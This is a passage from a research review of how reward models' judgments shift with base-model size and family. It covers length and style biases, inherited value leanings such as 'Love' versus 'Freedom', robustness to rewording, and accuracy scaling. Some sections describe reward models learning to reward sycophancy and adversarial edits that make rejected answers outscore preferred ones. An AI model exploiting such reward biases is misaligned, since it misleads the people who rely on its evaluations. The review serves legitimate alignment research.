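They also replaced the similarity scores with ones based only on the length of the descriptions. When choosing among unseen actions, the program made about 18 immoral choices in 1,000 with people's similarity ratings and about 438 with the length-based scores. This supports the first step of the three-feature example, in which a model that represents only length can't learn what people value.

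It is less clear that more capable models are more human-like. The match with people's similarity ratings was 0.15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.40 for GPT-4, but only 0.30 for a later version of GPT-4 and 0.36 for GPT-4o. A small open model made for comparing sentences reached 0.32. The study's human ratings were averages over English-speaking internet users in the United States, which hides any disagreement among them.

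If better representations raise accuracy, reward models must eventually agree more, because two models that are each right on 95% of pairs can disagree on at most 10% of them. This argument holds only where the labels have a clear answer. Two judges that each matched the labels about 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers did, could disagree on as many as 74% of pairs.

### What researchers have found inside the models

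The best evidence that size changes the features behind a score comes from the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. They used direct preference optimization to train Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Each model then summarised new posts, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in its implicit reward was explained by length alone. That share was much higher for the smallest model than for the other two, and it was also higher when the training settings kept a model closer to its starting point. Those settings don't explain the smallest model's greater reliance on length, because it moved further from its starting point than the others did under the same settings.

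The researchers hypothesize that models with limited capacity extrapolate from simple features. This fits the example, where the richer model in the second row relies less on length than the model in the first. But each model scored its own summaries, not a fixed set, so the result doesn't show how many verdicts would change if a larger model replaced a smaller one.

Some evidence also supports the third row. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward as a weighted sum of named behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Google's Gemma model supplied the preference labels, guided by the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. That constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the learned weight on sycophancy was positive. The paper notes that a reward model is less able to learn a bias if its features don't represent the relevant information. Here the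 labels seem to have favoured sycophancy, whereas the labels in the three-feature example don't settle whether flattery should be rewarded. In both cases, a reward model that represents flattery can learn to reward it.

Real features are also less separate than those in the example. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tried to remove reward models' bias towards agreeing with the user by editing their internal activations. It used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. The edits couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that answers exploiting a reward model's bias towards length lie in nearly the same region of its representation space as answers exploiting its bias towards flattery. A stronger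 base model would help only if it separated such features better, and neither paper compares models of different sizes.

One tool for that comparison is *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that traces a reward model's score to its internal components, using the score layer's weights as the reference direction. The paper tests it on two reward models, both with 8 billion parameters. The comparisons across sizes come from ordinary language models, and their results are mixed.

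Some features do carry over from smaller models to larger ones. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, learned a mapping from a smaller model's internal states to a larger model's. They used it to transfer steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its internal state, and concluded that representations from small models can guide large ones. But even when a feature carries over, the larger model may add new features or change the feature's relative size. In the example, either change was enough to reverse a verdict.

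In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) extracted a direction for each of 20 human values, such as benevolence and conformity, from models' internal representations. They compared the similarities between directions with a psychological theory that arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. Larger models matched the theory better within both the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 families. Size predicted the match poorly across families, with Gemma-4-31B scoring 0.38 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scoring 0.41. Instruction tuning also weakened the match, from 0.46 to 0.24 in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Developers often build reward models on instruction-tuned models, so these reward models may lose some of the benefit of a larger base model. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise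 found that moral concepts appear as directions during pretraining and that later training selectively changes them.

As models grow, they also become more human-like in some respects than in others. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) compares how people and five language models rated 766 words on ten aspects of meaning. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's overall, but the biggest gaps were in emotion, social content and whether a word refers to something alive. Judgments of kindness or offence plausibly depend on these aspects.

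Researchers also haven't settled whether strong models come to represent the world alike, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes the conflicting evidence partly to the choice of measure. Larger models agree more about which inputs are most similar to each other. Their agreement on the whole pattern of similarities also appears to rise with size, but that trend largely disappears after a statistical correction. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and concluded that they represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently. However, untrained networks scored higher on its similarity measure than trained ones (0.86 against 0.61), so a high score may partly reflect a shared architecture.

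### What each argument predicts

If underspecification is the main cause of changed verdicts, old and new reward models should agree closely on pairs that resemble the training data. They should disagree more on unfamiliar answers, and on pairs where features that usually occur together, such as length and correctness, are split between the two answers. Retraining on the same base model with another seed should produce some of the same disagreement, and training on more varied comparisons should reduce it.

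If the argument from ontological crises is right, a better base model will change judgments, and more labels of the same kind won't remove those changes. The changes should be concentrated where the new base model makes distinctions that the old one didn't. Two strong models that make the same distinctions should agree with each other more than either does with a weaker predecessor.

If Wynn and colleagues' argument extends to reward models, most changed judgments should be corrections, and agreement should rise with capability even on unfamiliar answers, at least where people share a standard. The length result also suggests that larger models will less often choose an answer merely because it is longer.

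High agreement among strong models would not be enough to confirm the hopeful view. In the example, all models that represent the three features equally strongly would choose the flattering answer in the new pair over the more correct one. To detect this shared error, researchers need pairs in which the flattering answer is wrong, labeled by someone who has checked the facts.

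## Do larger reward models judge more accurately, and on which questions?

Larger reward models usually match the reference labels more often than smaller ones trained on the same comparisons. The gain is large on questions whose answers can be checked and small on those where people choose by taste. On one test of harmlessness, the larger model mostly does worse.

### What a tenfold increase adds

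Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their accuracy on helpfulness comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 × log(D / (8 × 10^4)).

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training comparisons. With 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 72%. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm next to the formula, but it uses the natural logarithm elsewhere, where it gives log(64) as about 4.2. With natural logarithms, a tenfold larger model adds about 1.6 percentage points and a tenfold larger dataset about 3.5. With base 10, the gains would be 0.7 and 1.5 points. With either base, a model would have to be about 140 times larger to gain as much as it would from ten times the data.

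The formula described one dataset but failed on a second, a set of human comparisons between summaries. On the second dataset, behaviour changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. Bai and colleagues suggest this might be because a model with 6 billion parameters generated the data.

They also found that the accuracy of larger reward models depends less on the mixture of training data. When they gave harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest. If this holds more widely, changing the data mixture between versions should disrupt a large reward model's judgments less than a small one's.

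Newer work also finds that the gains shrink as reward models get larger. *SoliReward* (2025) trains reward models to score generated videos. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by up to 5 points, but going from 8 to 14 billion added little. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with larger generative reward models tend to be better.

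### Three patterns in 15 million comparisons

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, ran a much larger experiment at Alibaba. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net upvotes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs, using each pair once, and measured the loss on 12 test sets as training progressed.

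Three of the test sets contain deceptive answers, which read well but include a factual error, miss the point or leave something out. The loss on these test sets fell steadily with more training data at every model size.

Six others have right or wrong answers and cover mathematics, code, general knowledge and following instructions. The smallest model improved on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on all six. Wang and colleagues call this emergence, meaning an ability that appears only in larger models. The three sizes are too far apart to show where the change happens or how sudden it is.

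The last three sets record preferences: votes by users of Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots), expert ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and verdicts by GPT-4. On these sets, the loss soon levelled off or rose, and the two larger models barely differed.

A reward model's loss can rise without its verdicts getting worse. Suppose a model picks the answer labelled as better on 65% of pairs, always by a margin of 1. Its average loss is 0.66. If all its margins double, the loss rises to 0.83, but the verdicts stay the same. Accuracy is therefore a better guide to the quality of the verdicts, and Wang and colleagues also report it for reward models they trained on standard preference datasets. The table compares two of these models, both trained on the same 800,000 comparisons, without the Stack Exchange data.

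| Test | 7B accuracy | 72B accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting inserted factual errors | 57.0% | 77.1% | +20 |
| Mathematics | 76.0% | 87.5% | +12 |
| General knowledge | 67.6% | 78.5% | +11 |
| Code | 61.4% | 71.9% | +11 |
| Graduate-level science | 56.8% | 62.2% | +5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.5% | 67.6% | +2 |
| Harmlessness | 66.8% | 63.7% | −3 |

Style seems to explain much of the larger model's advantage on factual errors. Wang and colleagues also report results with "style control", a formula that combines the difference in the reward model's scores with differences in length and formatting, using the weights that best predict the labels. With style control, the smaller model reaches 82.2% and the larger one 85.7%. The smaller model's scores apparently reflected most of the errors, but length and formatting affected the scores more. Some of the improvement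 from style control may occur because length and formatting themselves help predict which answer contains the error.

The drop on harmlessness is less likely to be chance. Wang and colleagues trained both sizes on three datasets, with and without the Stack Exchange stage, and the larger model did worse on this test in five of the six cases. During the Stack Exchange training, the largest model's loss on the test rose while the smallest model's fell. Wang and colleagues link this to requests that only look harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game, which the models treated more cautiously as training went on. They suggest that answers to such questions might sometimes help with real weapons. The benchmark's labels come mainly from GPT-4, so a lower score may reflect a stricter standard as much as a mistake.

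### Why is the curve for preferences flat?

Wang and colleagues' main explanation is style. Their models' choices depended less on length and formatting as model size and training data grew. If a test's human or model labellers favour long answers, a reward model that stops rewarding length will lose points on that test, even if it gets better at judging content.

Their training results support the first part of this. Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of validation pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. Further training raised accuracy on the second group and left accuracy on the first about the same. This resembles the earlier three-feature example, in which a model that represents only length is replaced by one that also represents correctness.

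The researchers also had the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models each choose the best of 256 answers to the same prompts. The larger model chose shorter answers on average, so the two must have disagreed on at least some prompts. Its choices did clearly better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose LLM judge is instructed to value concise answers. On AlpacaEval, whose judge gets no such instruction, its choices did better only after a correction for length.

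Style can't fully explain the lack of improvement, though. With style control, the largest model beats the 7-billion-parameter one on Chatbot Arena votes, but neither improves with more training data. Style control made almost no difference on the expert ratings, where the curve was already flat. Wang and colleagues call the lack of improvement an open question.

Another possibility is that annotators disagree too much for any model to do better. Suppose two people give the same verdict on 63% of pairs, the rate Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's researchers and its hired workers. If each person has the same probability of picking the more popular answer on every pair, that probability must be about 75%, since 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63. A reward model that always picked the more popular answer would then score only about 75%, and making it larger wouldn't help.

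After training on standard preference datasets, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on Chatbot Arena votes in all six cases, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, so the smaller model hadn't already reached a ceiling set by disagreement. Disagreement probably does limit accuracy on these votes, but it doesn't explain why the two sizes did equally well after the Stack Exchange training.

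The results fit better with the idea that Stack Exchange voters and chatbot users want different things from an answer, beyond a difference in preferred length. Training on more of the votes would then teach the model a standard that differs from the test's, while training on chatbot comparisons would let the larger model benefit from its size again. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict of this kind. It could also explain the flat curve on the expert ratings, which should be less noisy because several annotators checked them for consensus.

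### Comparing verdicts with a third judge

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. They trained reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 93,000 comparisons, using four random seeds for each size. Accuracy rose with size, from 62.8% to 66.9% to 68.9%, and the standard deviation between seeds was less than half a point. The figures were almost the same on summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data.

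The effect of model size varied a lot between batches of test comparisons, which the averages don't show. Accuracy rose from 50.8% for the smallest model to 65.3% for the largest on one batch, but fell from 77.1% to 74.5% on another.

The gain also depended on how firmly people preferred one summary. The labels include a confidence rating from 1 to 9. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 10 points on pairs rated 1 and 7 points on pairs rated 9, but only 1 or 2 points on pairs rated 4 or 6. Huang and colleagues treat 1 as the lowest confidence and are puzzled that accuracy is so high there. But the ratings skip 5, so it seems more likely that 1 and 9 both mark a firm choice, one for each summary, and that 4 and 6 mark near ties. If so, larger models help least when people barely prefer one summary to the other, as the annotator-disagreement explanation predicts.

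Huang and colleagues also compared each reward model's judgments with those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on the same pairs. Agreement was about 40% for the smallest reward model, 72.6% for the mid-sized one and 76.7% for the largest. They conclude that the smallest model had learned a different set of preferences.

These figures also give a minimum for how often the reward models disagree with each other. Each pair allows only two verdicts, so if one reward model agrees with GPT-3.5 on 40% of pairs and another on 77%, they must disagree with each other on at least 37%. Their accuracies alone would imply a minimum of only 6%. For the two larger models, the GPT-3.5 comparison implies that they disagree on between 4% and 51% of pairs.

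The 40% figure is strange, however. The smallest model matched the human labels 63% of the time. If GPT-3.5 also matched them more than half the time and the two models' errors were independent, they would agree on more than half the pairs. Either the small model systematically chose the opposite of what GPT-3.5 chose, perhaps because of a simple feature such as length, or something went wrong in the comparison. The rise from 73% to 77% is more believable, and it modestly supports the idea that stronger models' judgments converge.

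### When the wording changes

A reward model can be accurate on ordinary comparisons even if its scores depend little on the question. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* with a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two similar questions with different answers. In one example, the first question asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). Given the first question, a reward model should score the first answer higher than the second.

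Shen and colleagues found that reward models built on LLaMA-7B chose the right answer to a question in 53.6% of cases and the right question for an answer in 49.4%, when chance is 50%. Three of the paper's authors, voting on 100 items, provided the human baseline of about 82% on both tasks. The same reward models scored 75.6% on ordinary preference tests. Training on examples in the same format as these tasks raised the two consistency scores to 64.2% and 62.9%, but raised the ordinary score by only one point. The ordinary tests alone would therefore have barely detected a large change in how the model judges. The experiment covered only one model size, so it can't show whether larger models do better.

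Later tests found related weaknesses in newer reward models. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question from reasoning problems barely affected the scores, while removing steps from the solution affected them strongly. The paper concludes that the models reward internally consistent solutions, whether or not they answer the question.

*reWordBench* (2025) applies 28 kinds of edits, such as paraphrasing, to the items in an existing benchmark. Most of the edits preserve the meaning, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the resulting drops in accuracy as large, even for minor edits. If rewording an answer changes a reward model's judgment, then how often two models of different sizes agree may depend on which wording the researchers happened to use.

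*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether style can override content. Each prompt has three correct and three incorrect answers, written in the same three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that this gives nine comparisons per prompt, and that the hard ones pair a correct answer with an incorrect answer in a more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that a reward model that judged only content would do well on both easy and hard comparisons. Among nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024, even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer.

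Reward models have improved on this benchmark since then, and larger ones score higher. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports overall scores of 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1% for reward models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The hard comparisons make up a third of the total, so the largest model must get at least 52% of them right, even if it makes no mistakes on the rest. The overall scores don't show how much of the gain from size comes from the hard comparisons.

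Size helps less reliably against deliberate manipulation. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin tested the Skywork-Reward-V2 series at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). They made small edits to rejected answers until these outscored the preferred ones, and inserted unrelated sentences into preferred answers to see whether the scores rose. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool. The 8-billion-parameter model was built on a different Llama release from the other two, so size may not be the only reason for the differences.

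### How much two sizes can still disagree

On the mathematics test, the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 76.0% and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 87.5%. The two models therefore disagree on at least 11.5% of pairs, the gap between their scores, and at most 36.5%, the sum of their error rates.

Accuracy limits disagreement between the two models much less for preferences. They matched 65.5% and 67.6% of Chatbot Arena votes, so they could disagree on anywhere from 2% to 67% of pairs. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 45%.

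## How much of a reward model's judgment comes from its base model?

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can rank values such as love and freedom differently if their developers started from different base models. More preference data usually shrinks the difference, but in several experiments some of it remained. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss this difference, because there is no correct answer to whether love is greater than freedom.

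### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* introduced exhaustive token search, which doesn't require researchers to choose test answers in advance. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer.

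The paper applied this to ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. One developer had trained two of them, a Llama and a Gemma, on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model ranked "LOVE" first, with "wonder" and "hope" near the top. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first with a score of 3.36, though "LOVE" was close behind at 3.25. It also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The bottom of the rankings differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mainly to fragments of code.

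Both reward models, though built on different base models, gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, probably because these words often appear in the rejected answers of preference datasets. If so, the error came from the preference comparisons rather than the base models.

To estimate the effect of the base model, the researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each pair of reward models agreed on the ranking. Whether a pair shared a base, considered alone, explained about 27% of the variance in agreement across pairs. This figure describes differences between pairs, not the share of a reward model's judgment that comes from its base.

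Even this figure is hard to interpret, because the ten models differed in other ways. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, while the Llama-based ones had 3 or 8 billion and ranked lower. When the researchers added size, developer and leaderboard rank to the analysis, closeness in rank explained nearly everything, and the effect of the base model was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (p < 0.10). But a good base model helps a reward model reach a high rank, so controlling for rank may hide some of the base model's influence, and data from ten published models can't settle how much.

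### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues then ran a larger test on the same ten reward models, using two categories from psychology. Agency concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). Each reward model scored 263 words from a dictionary of the two categories as answers to 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the greatest thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording, such as "best" for "greatest" or "of all time" for "ever".

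When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the question was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. A reward model that gave high scores to words like "family" whatever the question would not produce this reversal.

The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow a bell curve, a value drawn at random from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

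The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" makes the two families look more different than they are. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Both families therefore had more communion words than agency words in the top ten, on average.

Christian and colleagues also tested 2,040 words related to five moral concerns. When the question was about the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, only care showed a clear reversal. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever family ranked the words higher for one question also did so for the other, which makes it less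 clear that these differences concern values at all.

### The difference exists before preference training

If the leaning comes from the base model, it should also appear in language models that have had no reward-model training. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each as an answer. The instruction-tuned versions, which developers commonly use as bases for reward models, showed the same split as the reward models, and so did the versions with only pretraining.

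They also calculated the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, for each of the 85,517 tokens in the comparison. "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. The researchers had not selected these words in advance, so this difference is among the largest between the two models on this question. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition", and all ten then ranked at the top.

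A leaning in a language model's word probabilities can affect a reward model even though developers replace the layer that produces those probabilities, because the new score layer reads the same internal state. As in the three-feature example, a feature that varies more in the base model may have more influence on the score. Christian and colleagues haven't shown which internal features carry the leaning, and they say finding out will require interpretability tools.

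Word frequency gives weaker evidence of the same kind of inheritance. A language model needs to learn which words are common, but a word's frequency shouldn't make it a better answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, all ten reward models gave higher scores to more common words when asked about the best thing. Much of this was because positive words are common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in only two of the ten models for that question, but in eight when the question was about the worst thing.

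### Does preference training remove the difference?

The published reward models differed in size, data and training method, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same settings and the same preference data for both, making two passes through about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and then ran exhaustive token search on each copy.

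The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four copies as each moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy". But about a third of the way through training, the rankings of the two categories settled, and the remaining gap persisted to the end.

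Both models kept learning after step 4,000, but the changes didn't bring them closer on agency and communion. The tau between the ranking at step 4,000 and the final ranking, at step 9,578, was about 0.75 for the Llama-based model and 0.85 for the Gemma-based one, so about 12% and 8% of token pairs, respectively, changed order between those steps. Underspecification would predict this lack of convergence if the remaining comparisons contain little information about whether agency or communion matters more.

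To test whether more data would help, the researchers trained further pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data made little difference, but roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma.

That number may not apply to other base models. In an exploratory test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did. On the Skywork data, the gap between Qwen and the others didn't narrow and may have widened. After training on 106,000 comparisons, Qwen-based reward models still differed from both Llama-based and Gemma-based ones.

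The training method may matter too. Christian and colleagues also tested published reward models from the GRM (Generalizable Reward Models) series, whose developers had used more than 630,000 comparisons, and still found a large gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models. GRM training keeps the layer that predicts words and adds a loss term that preserves the model's ability to write text. This plausibly also preserves the base model's leanings, although nobody has checked by training the same models with and without the extra term. The pair in the "Love" and "Freedom" example comes from this series, so it may show more of the base model's influence than an ordinary reward model would.

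The base models in the controlled runs differ slightly in size as well as in family. Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds and don't report repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the size of the gap would vary from seed to seed. The runs also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of changing all the original weights, and training the whole network might move a reward model further from its base. Still, the gap went in the same direction as in the published reward models and the language models themselves, which would be unlikely if the seed had caused it.

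### Does the gap grow with size?

Christian and colleagues found a hint that larger base models retain more of their original leaning, although they might be expected to learn people's preferences better and retain less. They made 21 pairings of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). For each pairing, they calculated the implicit reward of "Freedom" and "Love" as answers to the "greatest thing ever" prompt. "Freedom" scored higher in all 21. The gap increased with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model.

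This is evidence about two words and one prompt, and it comes from language models, not from reward models trained at each size. The measure itself also makes the trend difficult to interpret. It is

score = ½ (p + q) × log(q / p),

where p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q is the probability that Llama gives to it. The score can grow because one model becomes more confident, even if its ranking of the two words stays the same.

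Suppose Llama gives "Freedom" a 30% probability, a small Gemma model gives it 1%, and a large one gives it 0.01%. The score is 0.53 with the small Gemma model and 1.20 with the large one. But if both Gemma models give "Love" a much higher probability than "Freedom", they favor the same answer, and the score is higher only because the larger model's output is more predictable.

The published scores suggest that something like this happened. The table shows the scores for the tokens "Freedom" and "Love" when Christian and colleagues compared the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model to each of the three Gemma models.

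| Gemma model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9B | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27B | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

The Llama model is the same in every row, so only Gemma's probabilities can have changed. From 9 to 27 billion parameters, the score for "Love" barely moved. Almost all of the increase came from "Freedom", so the largest Gemma model must have given that word a much smaller probability than the smaller ones did. That could reflect a stronger leaning towards communion, or larger models may generally concentrate their probability on a single answer.

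The pairings show that the difference isn't limited to small models, with no sign that it disappears with scale. Whether it also grows in trained reward models is unknown. Christian and colleagues list scaling laws for model size and data quantity as future work.

If the leanings come from pretraining data, moving to the next model in a family should change them less than switching families. Ahrabian and colleagues offer some indirect support. They compared the probabilities that seven language models assigned to each of a million documents, including books, code and encyclopedia articles. Three generations of Qwen models were the most alike, which suggests that their pretraining data overlapped considerably. The paper didn't test whether reward models built on successive generations also make similar judgments.

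### Do one-word answers tell us anything about long ones?

People seldom want one-word answers from an assistant, and preference datasets consist mostly of longer ones. Reward models are therefore most likely to disagree on unfamiliar answers like these. Two reward models could rank "Love" and "Freedom" differently and still agree on nearly every pair of answers that a policy would write.

Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit the questions researchers can study, but they reply that the results held across all 54 prompts and that the earlier paper found similar patterns in longer answers. Scoring every long answer is impossible, so that paper used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens in an arbitrary string to raise the reward model's score. The highest-scoring strings included "LOVE" between formatting marks and a longer, ungrammatical string that praised "authentic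 Love".

These searches support the reply only weakly, because the paper describes them for a single reward model, the 2-billion-parameter one based on Gemma. They suggest that its preference for love extends to longer strings, but they can't show that a Llama-based model would prefer something else. The strings are also unlike anything a policy would normally write.

In another test in the same paper, the researchers asked the ten reward models which "single thing, person, or concept" is the greatest ever. The models ranked thousands of entries, averaging about two words each, from a website where people vote on such questions. Five of the ten put "Unconditional love" first, and at least three of those five were built on Llama. A Llama-based reward model may therefore rank agency words higher than a Gemma-based one does and still rank love first when the question is worded differently.

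Better evidence about long answers comes from Malik and colleagues, who tested whether reward models favour text written by their own base model. They collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu rank the answers to each prompt. (Tulu 3 is a series of openly documented models built on Llama.) They then checked whether, for example, Qwen-based reward models ranked Qwen's answers higher than the other reward models did. Differences in answer quality didn't spoil this comparison, because every reward model ranked the same answers.

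They did, and so did the Llama and Tulu groups. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The data also had an effect, as reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers written by Tulu, favoured Tulu's answers more. *One Bias After Another* also found, in five high-quality reward models, biases towards the styles of particular models.

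The practical effect depends on where the answers come from. If a developer compares answers from several language models, replacing a Llama-based judge with a Qwen-based one could rank Qwen's answers higher even though the answers haven't changed. If every answer comes from the same policy, a bonus that applies equally to all of them cancels out. The judge's base model would still matter if some of the policy's answers resembled that model's style more than others.

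Malik and colleagues' benchmark results also show that the base model affects how reward models judge full answers, here on questions that have a right answer. They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on the same combined preference data. The best reward model from each base had nearly the same average score, at 72.8 and 73.3. But the Qwen-based one was 10 points better on mathematics, 10 points worse on safety and 9 points worse at recognising answers that stay on topic. These gaps mean that the two models had different results on at least 108 of the 1,128 prompts in those three categories. Training noise alone is unlikely to explain the 10-point difference in safety.

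### Which base models give accurate reward models?

Ahrabian and colleagues compared 40 chat models with between 0.5 and 10.3 billion parameters. They trained each model once with the Bradley–Terry method and once with regression, in which the model learns to predict people's ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They then combined the predicted ratings into a single score.

Reward models trained with regression on bases of more than 6 billion parameters scored between 72.2% and 88.1% on RewardBench. The base model's generation mattered as well as its size. Reward models built on three successive generations of Qwen with about 7 billion parameters scored 75.2%, 81.0% and 86.5%. Within the newest generation, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised the score by 5.7 points, about half the 11.3-point gain from the oldest of the three generations to the newest.

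The best base model depended on the training method. With regression, Gemma 2 9B scored 88.1% and Microsoft's Phi-3-small scored 72.4%. With the Bradley–Terry method, Phi-3-small scored slightly higher, at 74.1% to Gemma's 72.3%. A developer who changes both at once therefore can't assume that the two effects are additive.

The base model's training history also affects the reward model's judgment. Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant in stages. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to imitate good example answers, and later stages use preferences or automatic checks of correctness. Tulu 3's developers published the model after each stage, which let Ahrabian and colleagues build a reward model from each version.

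| Starting model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 after direct preference optimization | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 15.5% relative to the pretrained model, mostly by improving judgments on safety and on difficult conversations. The later stages lowered it by 3% to 5%. Reasoning fell the most, from 85.8% to 78.5%, even though the last stage was meant to improve mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that training a model to please people may slightly weaken its other abilities. They also note that most of the benchmark's reasoning questions are about code, and that they had few models with published stages to test.

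Malik and colleagues didn't find this loss when they built reward models from the same three versions of Tulu 3. The reward model built from the supervised fine-tuned version averaged 68.2 on their benchmark, and those built from the two later versions each averaged 68.7. They trained on about 350,000 comparisons, while Ahrabian and colleagues deliberately used a small dataset. Christian and colleagues' results suggest this difference could matter, because the starting model influences the outcome less when there are more comparisons. Indeed, when Malik and colleagues used only one of their two datasets, the later versions scored 0.7 to 1.5 points lower than the first. But they had also tried more training settings on the first version, which gave it a better chance of a high score.

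On the full data, the reward model's average score barely changed between the supervised fine-tuned and final versions of Tulu 3, but its factual accuracy score rose from 73.3 to 76.4 and its safety score fell from 89.8 to 86.4.

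## Do language models' own preferences become steadier and more alike with scale?

An LLM judge with no preference training is guided only by its prompt, so where the prompt leaves room for judgment, its verdicts depend on the underlying model's own preferences. ("Preference" here means only a pattern in a model's choices.) If these preferences became steadier and more alike as models grew, developers could expect fewer verdicts to change when they moved such a judge to a larger model.

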